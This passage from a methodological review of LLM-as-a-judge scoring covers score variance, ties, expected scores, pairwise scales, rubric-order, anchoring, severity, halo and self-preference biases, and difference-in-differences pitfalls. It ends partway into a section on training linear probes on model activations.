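Averages hide much of this variation. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the Spearman correlation between the average scores and the intended levels stayed near 0.88. The answers came from three widely separated levels, which made the test easy. Yeadon and colleagues also found that temperature barely changed a judge's average error on 1,151 physics questions. In *Behind Aggregate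 Scores* (2026), rerunning Arena-Hard with nothing changed moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts.

Temperature zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the rate at which repeated verdicts changed fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) offers three likely reasons:

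- Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. That order may depend on how many requests a server is handling at once.
- Some models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and other users' requests can affect which ones.
- A provider may send the same request to different hardware.

Earlier work documents all three, but the paper didn't test which of them caused the changes it measured.

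Repeating the prompt and combining the answers also helps, but it takes more compute. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy on the summary task by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. They also report that switching off sampling harms accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the normal variation between runs.

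### Ties

Heaping causes ties, which matter most when researchers use scores to pick the better of two answers. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often a judge gave a higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred. Their strict measure counts a tie as an error and their lenient measure counts it as correct, so the difference between them is the share of ties. The table shows the results for two judges on both scales.

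| Judge and scale | Preferred answer scores higher | Tie | Preferred answer scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges, but only Llama gained much from it, because fewer ties help only if the judge can tell the answers apart. About 72% of Llama's broken ties became correct choices. For InternLM the share was almost exactly half, which is no better than chance.

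Gondara and colleagues studied a common use of scores, selecting the best answer to each prompt as training data. With yes-or-no verdicts, at least two answers tied for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts, so the choice among them was random. The share was 60% to 66% on a 1 to 5 scale and 40% to 47% on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers then trained models on the selected answers and found no reliable difference between the formats, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

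### Expected scores

Both ties and unstable scores can arise from a judge whose probabilities are informative. Suppose a judge rates two texts on a scale of 1 to 9 and gives the scores these probabilities:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Text B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |

The most likely score is 8 for both texts, so they tie. If researchers instead sample one score for each text at temperature 1, A scores higher 50% of the time, the texts tie 30% of the time and B scores higher 20% of the time. The expected score, which weights every score by its probability, is 0.6 + 2.1 + 4.0 + 0.9 = 7.6 for text A and 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.4 + 3.6 = 6.9 for text B. This breaks the tie without sampling. The expected score is also less sensitive to small rounding differences in the hardware. If 7 and 8 are almost tied as the most likely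 score, a tiny change in their probabilities can switch the most likely score from 7 to 8 but hardly moves the average.

Wang and colleagues tested expected scores with four judges on two benchmarks of paired chatbot answers. Across scoring and direct comparison, expected scores beat the judge's most likely output in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, expected scores raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

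Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modal scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and its expected scores picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counted as half a point, this alone adds almost 4 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama gives almost 7. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's modal scores tied even more often, on 20% of pairs, probably because it kept giving the same few numbers.

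The benefit is less clear when the goal is to match human ratings on a scale. Licht and colleagues found that expected scores were usually more accurate than modal scores on their political texts. But Girrbach and colleagues found that the two methods had similar correlations with reference ratings of chatbot answers, averaging near 0.6 for strong judges. On the paired answers, expected scores improved accuracy by up to 5 points. This difference makes sense because a tie doesn't show which of two answers is better, while rounding lowers a correlation over thousands of texts only slightly.

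### When expected scores don't help

Using the expected score doesn't spread out bunched scores if the judge puts nearly all the probability on one number. With 0.99 on 8 and 0.01 on 7, the expected score is 7.99. Licht and colleagues saw this with Llama-3.3-70B, whose scores for the advertisements stayed bunched near the ends of the scale even after averaging. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, its RMSE was 0.29, compared with 0.13 for Qwen2.5-72B. Yet its Spearman correlation was almost as high, at 0.89 versus 0.91. Differences like that between 7.98 and 7.99 may be enough to put texts in the right order, but they are a poor measure of how far apart the texts are.

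Asking a judge to reason before it scores has a similar effect. Once it has written that an answer is good but has a small error, only one or two scores fit the explanation. The judge's uncertainty now affects which explanation it writes, and the probabilities of the score tokens no longer show it. Wang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o for a short explanation first reduced the average standard deviation of its score distribution on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. In their scoring tests, expected scores were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

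This doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse in general, because the judges were models from 2024 or earlier and each wrote only one brief explanation per prompt. Averaging the scores from several different explanations would recover some of the lost spread, but the paper didn't test this.

The third obstacle is limited access to token probabilities, which some interfaces hide and others show only for the most likely tokens. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, the interface returned 20 tokens, and at least one score from 1 to 9 was usually missing for more than 90% of the texts. This probably does little harm, since a missing score must be less likely than all 20 tokens returned. If the probabilities are hidden, researchers can estimate the expected score at the chosen temperature by averaging repeated samples. For text A in the example, a single sample has a standard deviation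 of 0.8, so the average of 16 samples would typically be off by about 0.2. A majority vote over the same samples would be worse, because it brings back the modal score and its ties.

Averaging one judge's scores also can't correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) averaged three runs of each judge on 977 essays from a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges still ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 points below them.

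### Building a scale from comparisons

Pairwise comparison avoids heaping in a different way, because the judge never has to choose a number. The Bradley-Terry model described earlier then turns the choices into a scale. Its formula can be rearranged as

$$\log\frac{P(i > j)}{P(j > i)} = z_i - z_j,$$

so the distance between the strengths of two texts depends on how reliably one beats the other. Suppose a judge compares three texts 20 times per pair. A beats B 16 times, B beats C 16 times, and A beats C 15 times. From the first two results alone, the odds of A beating C should be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. The actual figure is 75%, so no set of strengths fits all three results exactly. The best compromise is 0.86 for A, 0 for B and −0.86 for C. With these strengths, the model predicts that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 85% of the time.

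If a perfectly consistent judge always prefers A to B and C, the fit keeps improving as A's estimated strength increases, so no finite value is best. Researchers therefore add a penalty for extreme strengths. They can also use the judge's probability of choosing each text instead of a single verdict, which preserves information about close calls.

Cancelling a judge's preference for a label as well as a position requires more prompts per comparison. Licht and colleagues used four versions of each prompt, swapping both the order and the labels of the two texts. Their smallest dataset has 334 texts and 6,489 pairs that people had compared. Judging all those pairs in four versions takes 25,956 prompts, while scoring the texts takes 334. In a small test on this dataset, doubling the number of pairs made little difference to the results, so a smaller sample of pairs may be enough for some purposes.

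### Which method gives the better scale?

Licht and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of political texts. People had compared survey answers for fear of immigration, the advertisements for negativity, and statements from US congressional hearings for grandstanding (giving opinions and sending political messages instead of asking for facts). For each set, the reference is a Bradley-Terry scale fitted to the human comparisons, and the test covers 100 texts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, with five examples in the prompt and all scores converted to a 0 to 1 scale.

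| Dataset | Spearman, expected scores | Spearman, pairwise | RMSE, expected scores | RMSE, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Expected scores put the texts in a slightly better order on all three datasets. Licht and colleagues conclude that expected scores with five examples consistently match or beat pairwise comparison, which in turn beats asking for a plain number. Expected scores also take far less computation, so they are the better default for ranking texts when the probabilities are available. Licht and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on human comparisons, and these often matched or beat prompting.

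However, pairwise comparison has lower errors in the table on two of the datasets, and much lower errors for grandstanding, so a researcher who needs to know how far apart two texts are may still prefer it. Some of this advantage may come from the test itself. The reference scale and the judge's pairwise scale both come from a Bradley-Terry model, so they are likely to have a similar shape, while scores from 1 to 9 may be spaced differently.

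To see how good these correlations are, Licht and colleagues compared two human measures. The Spearman correlation between direct ratings and a scale built from other people's comparisons was 0.77 for fear of immigration and 0.85 for the advertisements. Qwen2.5-72B's expected scores correlated with the comparison scale at 0.85 and 0.91, and with the direct ratings at 0.72 and 0.90. The model's scores therefore agreed with the human measures about as well as those measures agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the model is more accurate than a person, because both human measures contain errors.

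Some of the judge's apparent mistakes were probably errors in the human scale used as the reference. The researchers selected 60 pairs of survey answers that the judge and the human scale had ranked in opposite orders, mostly by a large margin. Four people then compared the texts without knowing which ranking was the judge's. A majority agreed with the judge on 41 pairs and with the human scale on one, and the other 18 had no clear winner. Two of the four raters had co-written the paper, and agreement among all four was modest (an alpha of 0.41). The sample also contains only extreme disagreements, so it doesn't show that the judge is right more often overall.

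The best method for choosing the better of two chatbot answers depends on which model is the judge. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench when it compared the answers directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%). Smaller models often did better when they scored the answers separately.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge can score one answer higher and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It counted a contradiction if the answer with the higher score lost or tied the comparison, or if two answers with equal scores didn't tie. With scores from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%.

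TrustJudge asks for a score on a 100-point scale, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This reduced the contradictions between scores and side-by-side comparisons to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came from using the probabilities, because an earlier method that also weighted scores by probability had already reduced the rates to 15.8% and 23.2%. Part of the reduction comes from how contradictions are defined, since a tie often counts as one and finer scores produce fewer ties. Coarse scores can't explain all the contradictions that remain. The judge may weigh different qualities when it sees two answers together, or one of its two verdicts may be wrong.

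Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefer A to C. Llama-3.1-70B produced at least one such contradiction in 15.2% of groups of five answers. The usual procedure is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. This cut the contradiction rate to 4.4%, but agreement with human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

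## What sways a judge's score apart from the property being graded?

A judge's scores can shift in a consistent direction because of something unrelated to the property, such as the order of the rubric or the length of the text. Researchers usually test for such a bias by changing one irrelevant feature, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the score changes. They found many of the best-known biases in tests where the judge picks the better of two answers. Some of these biases are weaker or untested when the judge scores one text at a time.

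### The order of the rubric and the labels for scores

While scoring a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers changed. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they tested five judges that scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, at temperature zero. Their standard prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The table shows how many scores changed when they altered one part of this prompt, for 2,780 chatbot answers from the BiGGen Bench benchmark.

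| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric runs from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 46.2% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 28.0% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A as scores | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 25.4% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals as scores | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 21.8% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer labelled 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 36.5% |

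Most of the changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score because of the reversed rubric, it moved by about 1.2 points on average.

A changed score isn't necessarily worse. In the last row, the new score may well be more accurate than the old one, because the reference answer shows the judge what a good answer contains. The researchers include a reference answer labelled 5 in the prompt for their own benchmark scores. The other four rows are better evidence of bias, since neither the order of the rubric nor the name of a score gives any information about the answer.

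Some scores would also have changed if the same prompt had been run again, and the study has no repeated baseline to show how many. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses a better design to test whether a judge scores differently when low numbers mean good and high numbers mean bad. It compares the disagreement between the two scoring directions with the disagreement between repeated runs of one prompt. Still, run-to-run variation at temperature zero is unlikely to explain shares of 20% to 46%, because only 3% to 8% of verdicts changed in the repeated tests described earlier.

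The simplest precaution is to use one prompt for a whole study. This makes scores comparable, although the prompt may shift all of them. Averaging over several rubric orders should cancel a judge's bias toward a position in the list, but it requires more prompts.

### The choice of scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scale of 0 to 5. Six judges and 12 graduate students rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and included toxic statements, summaries and chatbot answers. Both groups could use fractions on every scale, so only the range differed.

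The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which treats the score of item $i$ from rater $j$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below that average, $\beta_j$ is how lenient rater $j$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. Unlike a Pearson correlation, the version they used counts differences in leniency as disagreement.

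Averaged over all tasks, judges agreed with people most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. This is moderate evidence for 0 to 5 as a default, but each of the six benchmarks had only 25 items, and the best scale was not the same for all of them. The human ratings also changed with the scale, so the study measured how well judges and people matched on each scale, not how close judges came to a fixed standard.

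That difference may explain why the 0 to 100 scale did better in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, where the human reference stayed the same and the judges had to round on the 1 to 7 scale. A longer scale loses this advantage when judges can give fractional scores.

Scores from different scales are also hard to compare. Jo and colleagues found that changing only the number of points on the scale moved 18.2% of texts into a different third of the scale, and adding or removing negative numbers moved 20.3%. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that judges were fairly consistent across scales on toxicity and sentence similarity, but much less so on summaries and chatbot answers.

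### Earlier scores left in the prompt

In many automated systems, a judge scores a draft, the draft is revised, and the judge scores it again with the first score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They used eight judges, 20 texts of moderate to good quality and a scale of 0 to 5. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another added that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and a previous score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. A third added only the mention of a revision. They ran each combination of judge, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 evaluations.

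Seven of the eight judges gave the same text lower scores when the prompt included the history. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Scores from DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B fell by 0.23 to 0.27, while the other three judges' scores hardly changed. With a pass mark of 4, including the history cut Claude's pass rate by 22 percentage points.

Psychologists call a similar effect in people *anchoring*, where an estimate moves towards a number the person has just seen. It isn't clear that the judges do the same. If they did, a previous score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 would. But on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.93 without the history, and with the history nearly all the probability moved to 4, whatever the previous score was. On a summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each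 extra point in the previous score, which does look like anchoring. The history also included the attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the previous score.

It's also debatable whether the judges made a mistake. They had no information showing that the previous scores were random, and a real low score from an earlier grader would be some evidence that a text is weak. But a researcher who wants an independent second opinion doesn't get one. Since every previous score was below 4, the study doesn't show whether a high score would raise the next one.

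Instructions did little to prevent the drop in scores. In a test with GPT-4.1 on the same summary, the history lowered the score by 0.43 points with the normal prompt, by 0.46 when the prompt told the judge to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 when the judge had to analyse each criterion first. The warning did work when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories instead of scoring on a scale. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%, but when the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was shown. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt avoids the problem.

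Other opinions in the prompt can have a similar effect. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites earlier work in which persuasive cues, including a majority's opinion, raised judges' scores for incorrect solutions to math problems.

### Harsh and lenient judges

*Severity* is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters for the same work. The best evidence on it comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, in which the judges' average marks for the same Brazilian exam essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Its author fixed the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, which leaves less room to select favourable results.

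Correlation with human marks does not measure these differences in severity. The correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, yet Sonnet's marks were 149 points lower on average. Trained people differ far less in severity. On four sets of English student essays, the average marks of two human raters differed by at most 1% of the score range, whereas the harshest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% apart. Comparing two people with 11 judges exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

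Educational researchers often separate severity from quality with a many-facet Rasch model. In its basic form, the model gives the odds that rater $j$ awards text $i$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$:

$$\log\frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

The text's quality is $\theta_i$, the rater's severity is $\alpha_j$, and the difficulty of the step up to score $k$ is $\tau_k$. Each extra unit of severity reduces a rater's odds of giving the higher score to 37% of their previous value. *LLM Judges as Raters* adds a term for each marking criterion.

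*Rating the Raters* (2026) used Rasch models to study judges' scores for properties such as insult and violence. Judges that did better on a general capability index tended to have higher estimated severity (a correlation of 0.52). For some properties, the estimated steps $\tau_k$ were out of order, which means that at least one score on the scale was never the most likely one for any text. The judges still agreed well with each other on most properties, so high agreement doesn't prove that a scale works as intended.

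Severity can also change when a provider updates a model. In the essay study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the marks by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years could mistake the drop in marks for a decline in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

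The usual remedy for severity is calibration, which measures the average difference between the judge's scores and human marks on a small set of essays, then subtracts it from the judge's scores. This reduced the average root mean squared error from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-marked essays and to 160 with 100. Correcting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 essays, but a large error remained because judges and people also disagree about which essays are better.

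The remaining error matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration and 10% afterwards. But the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

Subtracting a constant also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. As with the British assignments, luck in the human marks explains some of this. To avoid this problem, the study grouped the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still favoured weak essays in two of the four sets, but they didn't in the third, and the pattern was reversed in the fourth. A correction that suits one exam may therefore fail on another.

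*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) develops a more formal correction for both scores and pairwise choices. It uses a small number of human labels to estimate each systematic gap between LLM judges and people, with a confidence interval.

### One criterion colouring the others

Judges often score several criteria at once, such as grammar, structure and argument. In a *halo effect*, an overall impression or a strong showing on one criterion raises the scores on the rest. This is hard to measure because people who write good arguments often have good grammar too, so their scores would rise together even without a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore removed the part of each score that the Rasch model explained, then checked whether the remainders for different criteria were still correlated.

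The judges showed a weaker halo than people when both scored the same English essays on the same criteria. The judges' median leftover correlation was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison had found the opposite, with an average of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for people, but the judges had marked Brazilian essays and the people had marked English ones, on different criteria. The author added the check on the same essays only after seeing the first result, and considers the question open.

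Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt reduced the halo in five of six cheaper judges and lowered the median from 0.31 to 0.16. An essay with five criteria then needs five prompts instead of one.

Some evidence suggests a similar problem when judges compare answers. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, and found correlations above 0.93 between scores on different criteria. For one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the criteria scores explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts. The correlations alone don't prove a halo, since an answer can be better in every respect. But criteria that explain so little of the verdicts can't be a good account of why one answer won.

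### Preference for a model's own text

If a judge gives its own answers the highest scores, it may be biased or it may write the best answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. In lists of eight answers, judges ranked their own 1.22 places higher than the other judges' rankings would suggest, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own nearly three places higher.

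In the raw scores, however, another GPT judge, Terra, rated its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges rated them, on a scale of 0 to 5. It still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Terra probably scores all answers harshly, which makes it seem to underrate its own when those scores are viewed alone.

Studies of pointwise scores offer weaker evidence of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own work and those it gave others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work among the best. After accounting for quality, the researchers found no significant self-preference on any criterion. The effect varied a lot from judge to judge, though, so some judges may still favor their own work even though the average effect is near zero.

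*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found the opposite of self-preference. GPT-4o rated its own survey answers 0.23 points below the rating each answer was meant to express, and its ratings varied too little. Its ratings of text by Claude were almost equally compressed, so the narrow spread was not caused by grading its own writing.

A judge may also favour answers from other models made by its own developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this in pairwise comparisons, using judges that never assess their own answers, and cites other work that found the same preference in rubric scoring. It argues that tests for this bias must account for answer quality, because a good judge should prefer a related model's answer when it is better.

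The obvious precaution is to choose judges from developers whose models are not being tested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose UDA, a method for reducing bias in comparisons without human labels. It adjusts Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players by their wins and losses, so that different judges' rankings become more alike. This can reduce a preference peculiar to one judge, but it won't help if all the judges favour the same style.

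### Length, style and position

A preference for longer answers is one of the most frequently cited biases, but recent evidence for it is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found very little of it in pairwise comparisons, below 0.011 on its measure. The paper tested only one rubric, and other instructions might give a different result.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models and people rated the verbosity of models' answers, which were scored one at a time. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. People apparently distinguish long answers from wordy ones, while the judges mostly respond to length. Averaging several judges' ratings wouldn't fix an error they share. The study's result is about verbosity ratings, so it doesn't show that length also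 raises scores for quality.

Some preferences show up only when a judge compares two items. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges that assess recorded speech. One judge gave louder recordings the same average score as the originals, but chose the louder version 59% of the time when given both. Judges also preferred recordings with richer content in 57% to 85% of comparisons, but showed no consistent preference when they scored each recording separately.

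A coarse scale can hide a small bias, because a recording's score rounds to the same value with or without it. The bias then decides comparisons between nearly equal recordings but has little effect on their scores. The size of a bias measured in pairwise comparisons is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error on a scale.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers a procedure that measures how sensitive a judge is to formatting and rubric structure, then limits how much that sensitivity can influence the results. In a test on rubric structure with GPT-3.5, the adjusted scores stayed very closely correlated with the original ones. This suggests that the procedure preserves most of the information in the original scores, but only a comparison with human ratings could show that the adjusted scores are more accurate.

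Apart from the order of options in a rubric, position bias arises when a judge compares answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that the answer shown first had an average advantage of 8.6 points, which reached 25 for one system. The bias was 1.23 times the typical difference between systems that the evaluation was meant to detect. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the bias on average.

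### When the test creates the bias

Sometimes the apparent bias comes from the test materials. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a study of Turkish and English answers in which a setting cut some of the deliberately false answers to a few words. These faulty texts produced a statistically strong 32-point effect that did not reflect the judges' real behaviour. Unequal samples can also produce a false effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the wording of the instructions seemed to change how a model's ratings differed by race, but the effect fell to about −0.01 points when the comparison used shared applications.

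*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used a *difference-in-differences* test, which compares one gap with another, to check whether peer reviews written with a language model's help favour scientific papers written with such help. Model-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than human reviews did, by 0.340 points for model-assisted papers and 0.244 points for other papers. The difference between the two gaps, 0.096 points, is the estimate of the extra favour shown to model-assisted papers, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.058).

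The same calculation can test judges for self-preference. Suppose models A and B each write answers, and each scores both sets from 1 to 7. A's answers deserve a 6 and B's deserve a 4. Model A scores accurately and model B scores every answer one point too high, so neither favours its own work.

| | A's answers | B's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge B, if the scale had no upper limit | 8 | 6 | 2 |
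| Judge B, on the real scale | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Without the scale's upper limit, the difference between the gaps would be 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. With the limit, it is 2 − 1 = 1, so judge A seems to favour its own answers by one point, but this effect comes entirely from judge B's leniency and the limit. Collecting more answers would only make the false result look more certain. If judge A were the lenient one, the result would be −1, and a real self-preference of one point could disappear.

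This problem can occur even when average scores are well below the maximum. Suppose A's answers deserve 3, 5 and 7, and B's deserve 1, 3 and 5. The lenient judge gives A's answers 5, 7 and 7, averaging 6.3, and B's 3, 5 and 7, averaging 5. The gap is 1.3 instead of 2, which creates a false self-preference of about 0.7 points.

This can happen even on a scale without a hard limit. A difference-in-differences test assumes that the two gaps would be equal without the bias. Whether that holds depends on the scale of measurement, as *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) explains. If a judge tends to avoid the highest scores, a step from 6 to 7 may represent a bigger improvement than a step from 4 to 5, so equal differences in quality would produce unequal gaps. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026)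 similarly notes that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced distorts estimated effects, however much data there is.

Comparing ranks is often enough to guard against this. In the example, both judges put A's answers first, so there is no sign of self-preference. A Tobit model instead treats a score of 7 as "7 or more" and estimates what the scores would have been without the limit. It usually assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which may not hold for heaped scores. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a Tobit model with limits at both ends to check whether people's survey answers had hit the top of the scale, and found no evidence that this had hidden an effect. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) avoids averages and estimates how the probability of each category changes.

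A ceiling on the scale is less of a problem in simpler tests, where a judge scores the same text with and without an irrelevant cue. If the cue has no effect, the two scores are equal with or without a ceiling. A ceiling can therefore mask a real bias but is unlikely to create a false one, unless the cue makes the scores noisier. The experiment with earlier scores was a test of this kind. Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text with an initial average between 3.0 and 4.5, and the history of earlier scores still lowered the scores in this group by 0.23 points. The ceiling could still distort comparisons between judges, such as the claim that Claude is more affected than GPT-4.1.

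The bottom of a scale causes the same problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment in users, repeated its whole analysis with a second judge. In the control conversations, the first judge often gave answers a 0 and averaged 0.29, while the second rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.21. Each test subtracts the control score from the score in the main condition, so the higher control scores shrank many of the effects. Negative effects rose from 1 of 24 to 8 of 24. A floor alone would normally shrink an effect rather than reverse it, so the second judge probably also read the rubric differently. The paper points to a clause that this judge seems to have applied too broadly. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, and the paper treats that ranking as its main result.

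## How is a probe trained to grade text, and what does it read?

A probe learns to predict human labels from a language model's activations, using any information in the activations that helps. That information may be the property researchers want to measure, a surface cue such as length, or the score the model is about to give. Good accuracy alone doesn't show which of these the probe uses.

### The procedure

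Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gives a full example with an ordered scale. The texts are short medical claims, and the label is the strength of the evidence for each claim, in four levels from very low to high. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a model with public weights, because a probe needs access to the activations. Tayebi Arasteh used 22 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.
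2. Run each text through the model once and store the vector at the last token after every layer. The model never changes, so the same stored vectors can serve for many probes.
3. Split the labelled texts into training, validation and test sets (here 14,425, 3,093 and 3,093 claims), and fit one linear model per layer on the training set.
4. Pick the layer whose probe does best on the validation set.
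5. Report how well that one probe does on the test set.

The validation set matters because a large model has dozens of layers, and when dozens of probes are compared on the same texts, the best score is partly due to luck. The most useful layers tend to be in the second half of the model, but before the end. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that a layer about 75% of the way through a version of GPT-4o worked best.

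### Numeric, binary and ordered labels

Let $h_i$ be the activation vector for text $i$ and $y_i$ its label. The probe has a vector $w$ with one weight for each number in $h_i$, and a constant $b$. For numeric labels, such as an average rating of 3.4, the usual choice is ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The sum is the squared error, and the last term penalises large weights. Without that penalty the probe would be close to useless on new texts. A vector in an 8-billion-parameter model may hold 4,096 numbers, while a researcher may have only 500 labels, so infinitely many sets of weights would reproduce every training label exactly, noise included. With a positive $\lambda$ there is only one solution. If the researcher first subtracts the averages from the activations and labels, it is

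$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y,$$

where each row of $H$ is the vector for one text. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the predictions towards the average label, so a ridge probe can compress the scale just as some judges do. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ on the validation set.

For binary labels, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability:

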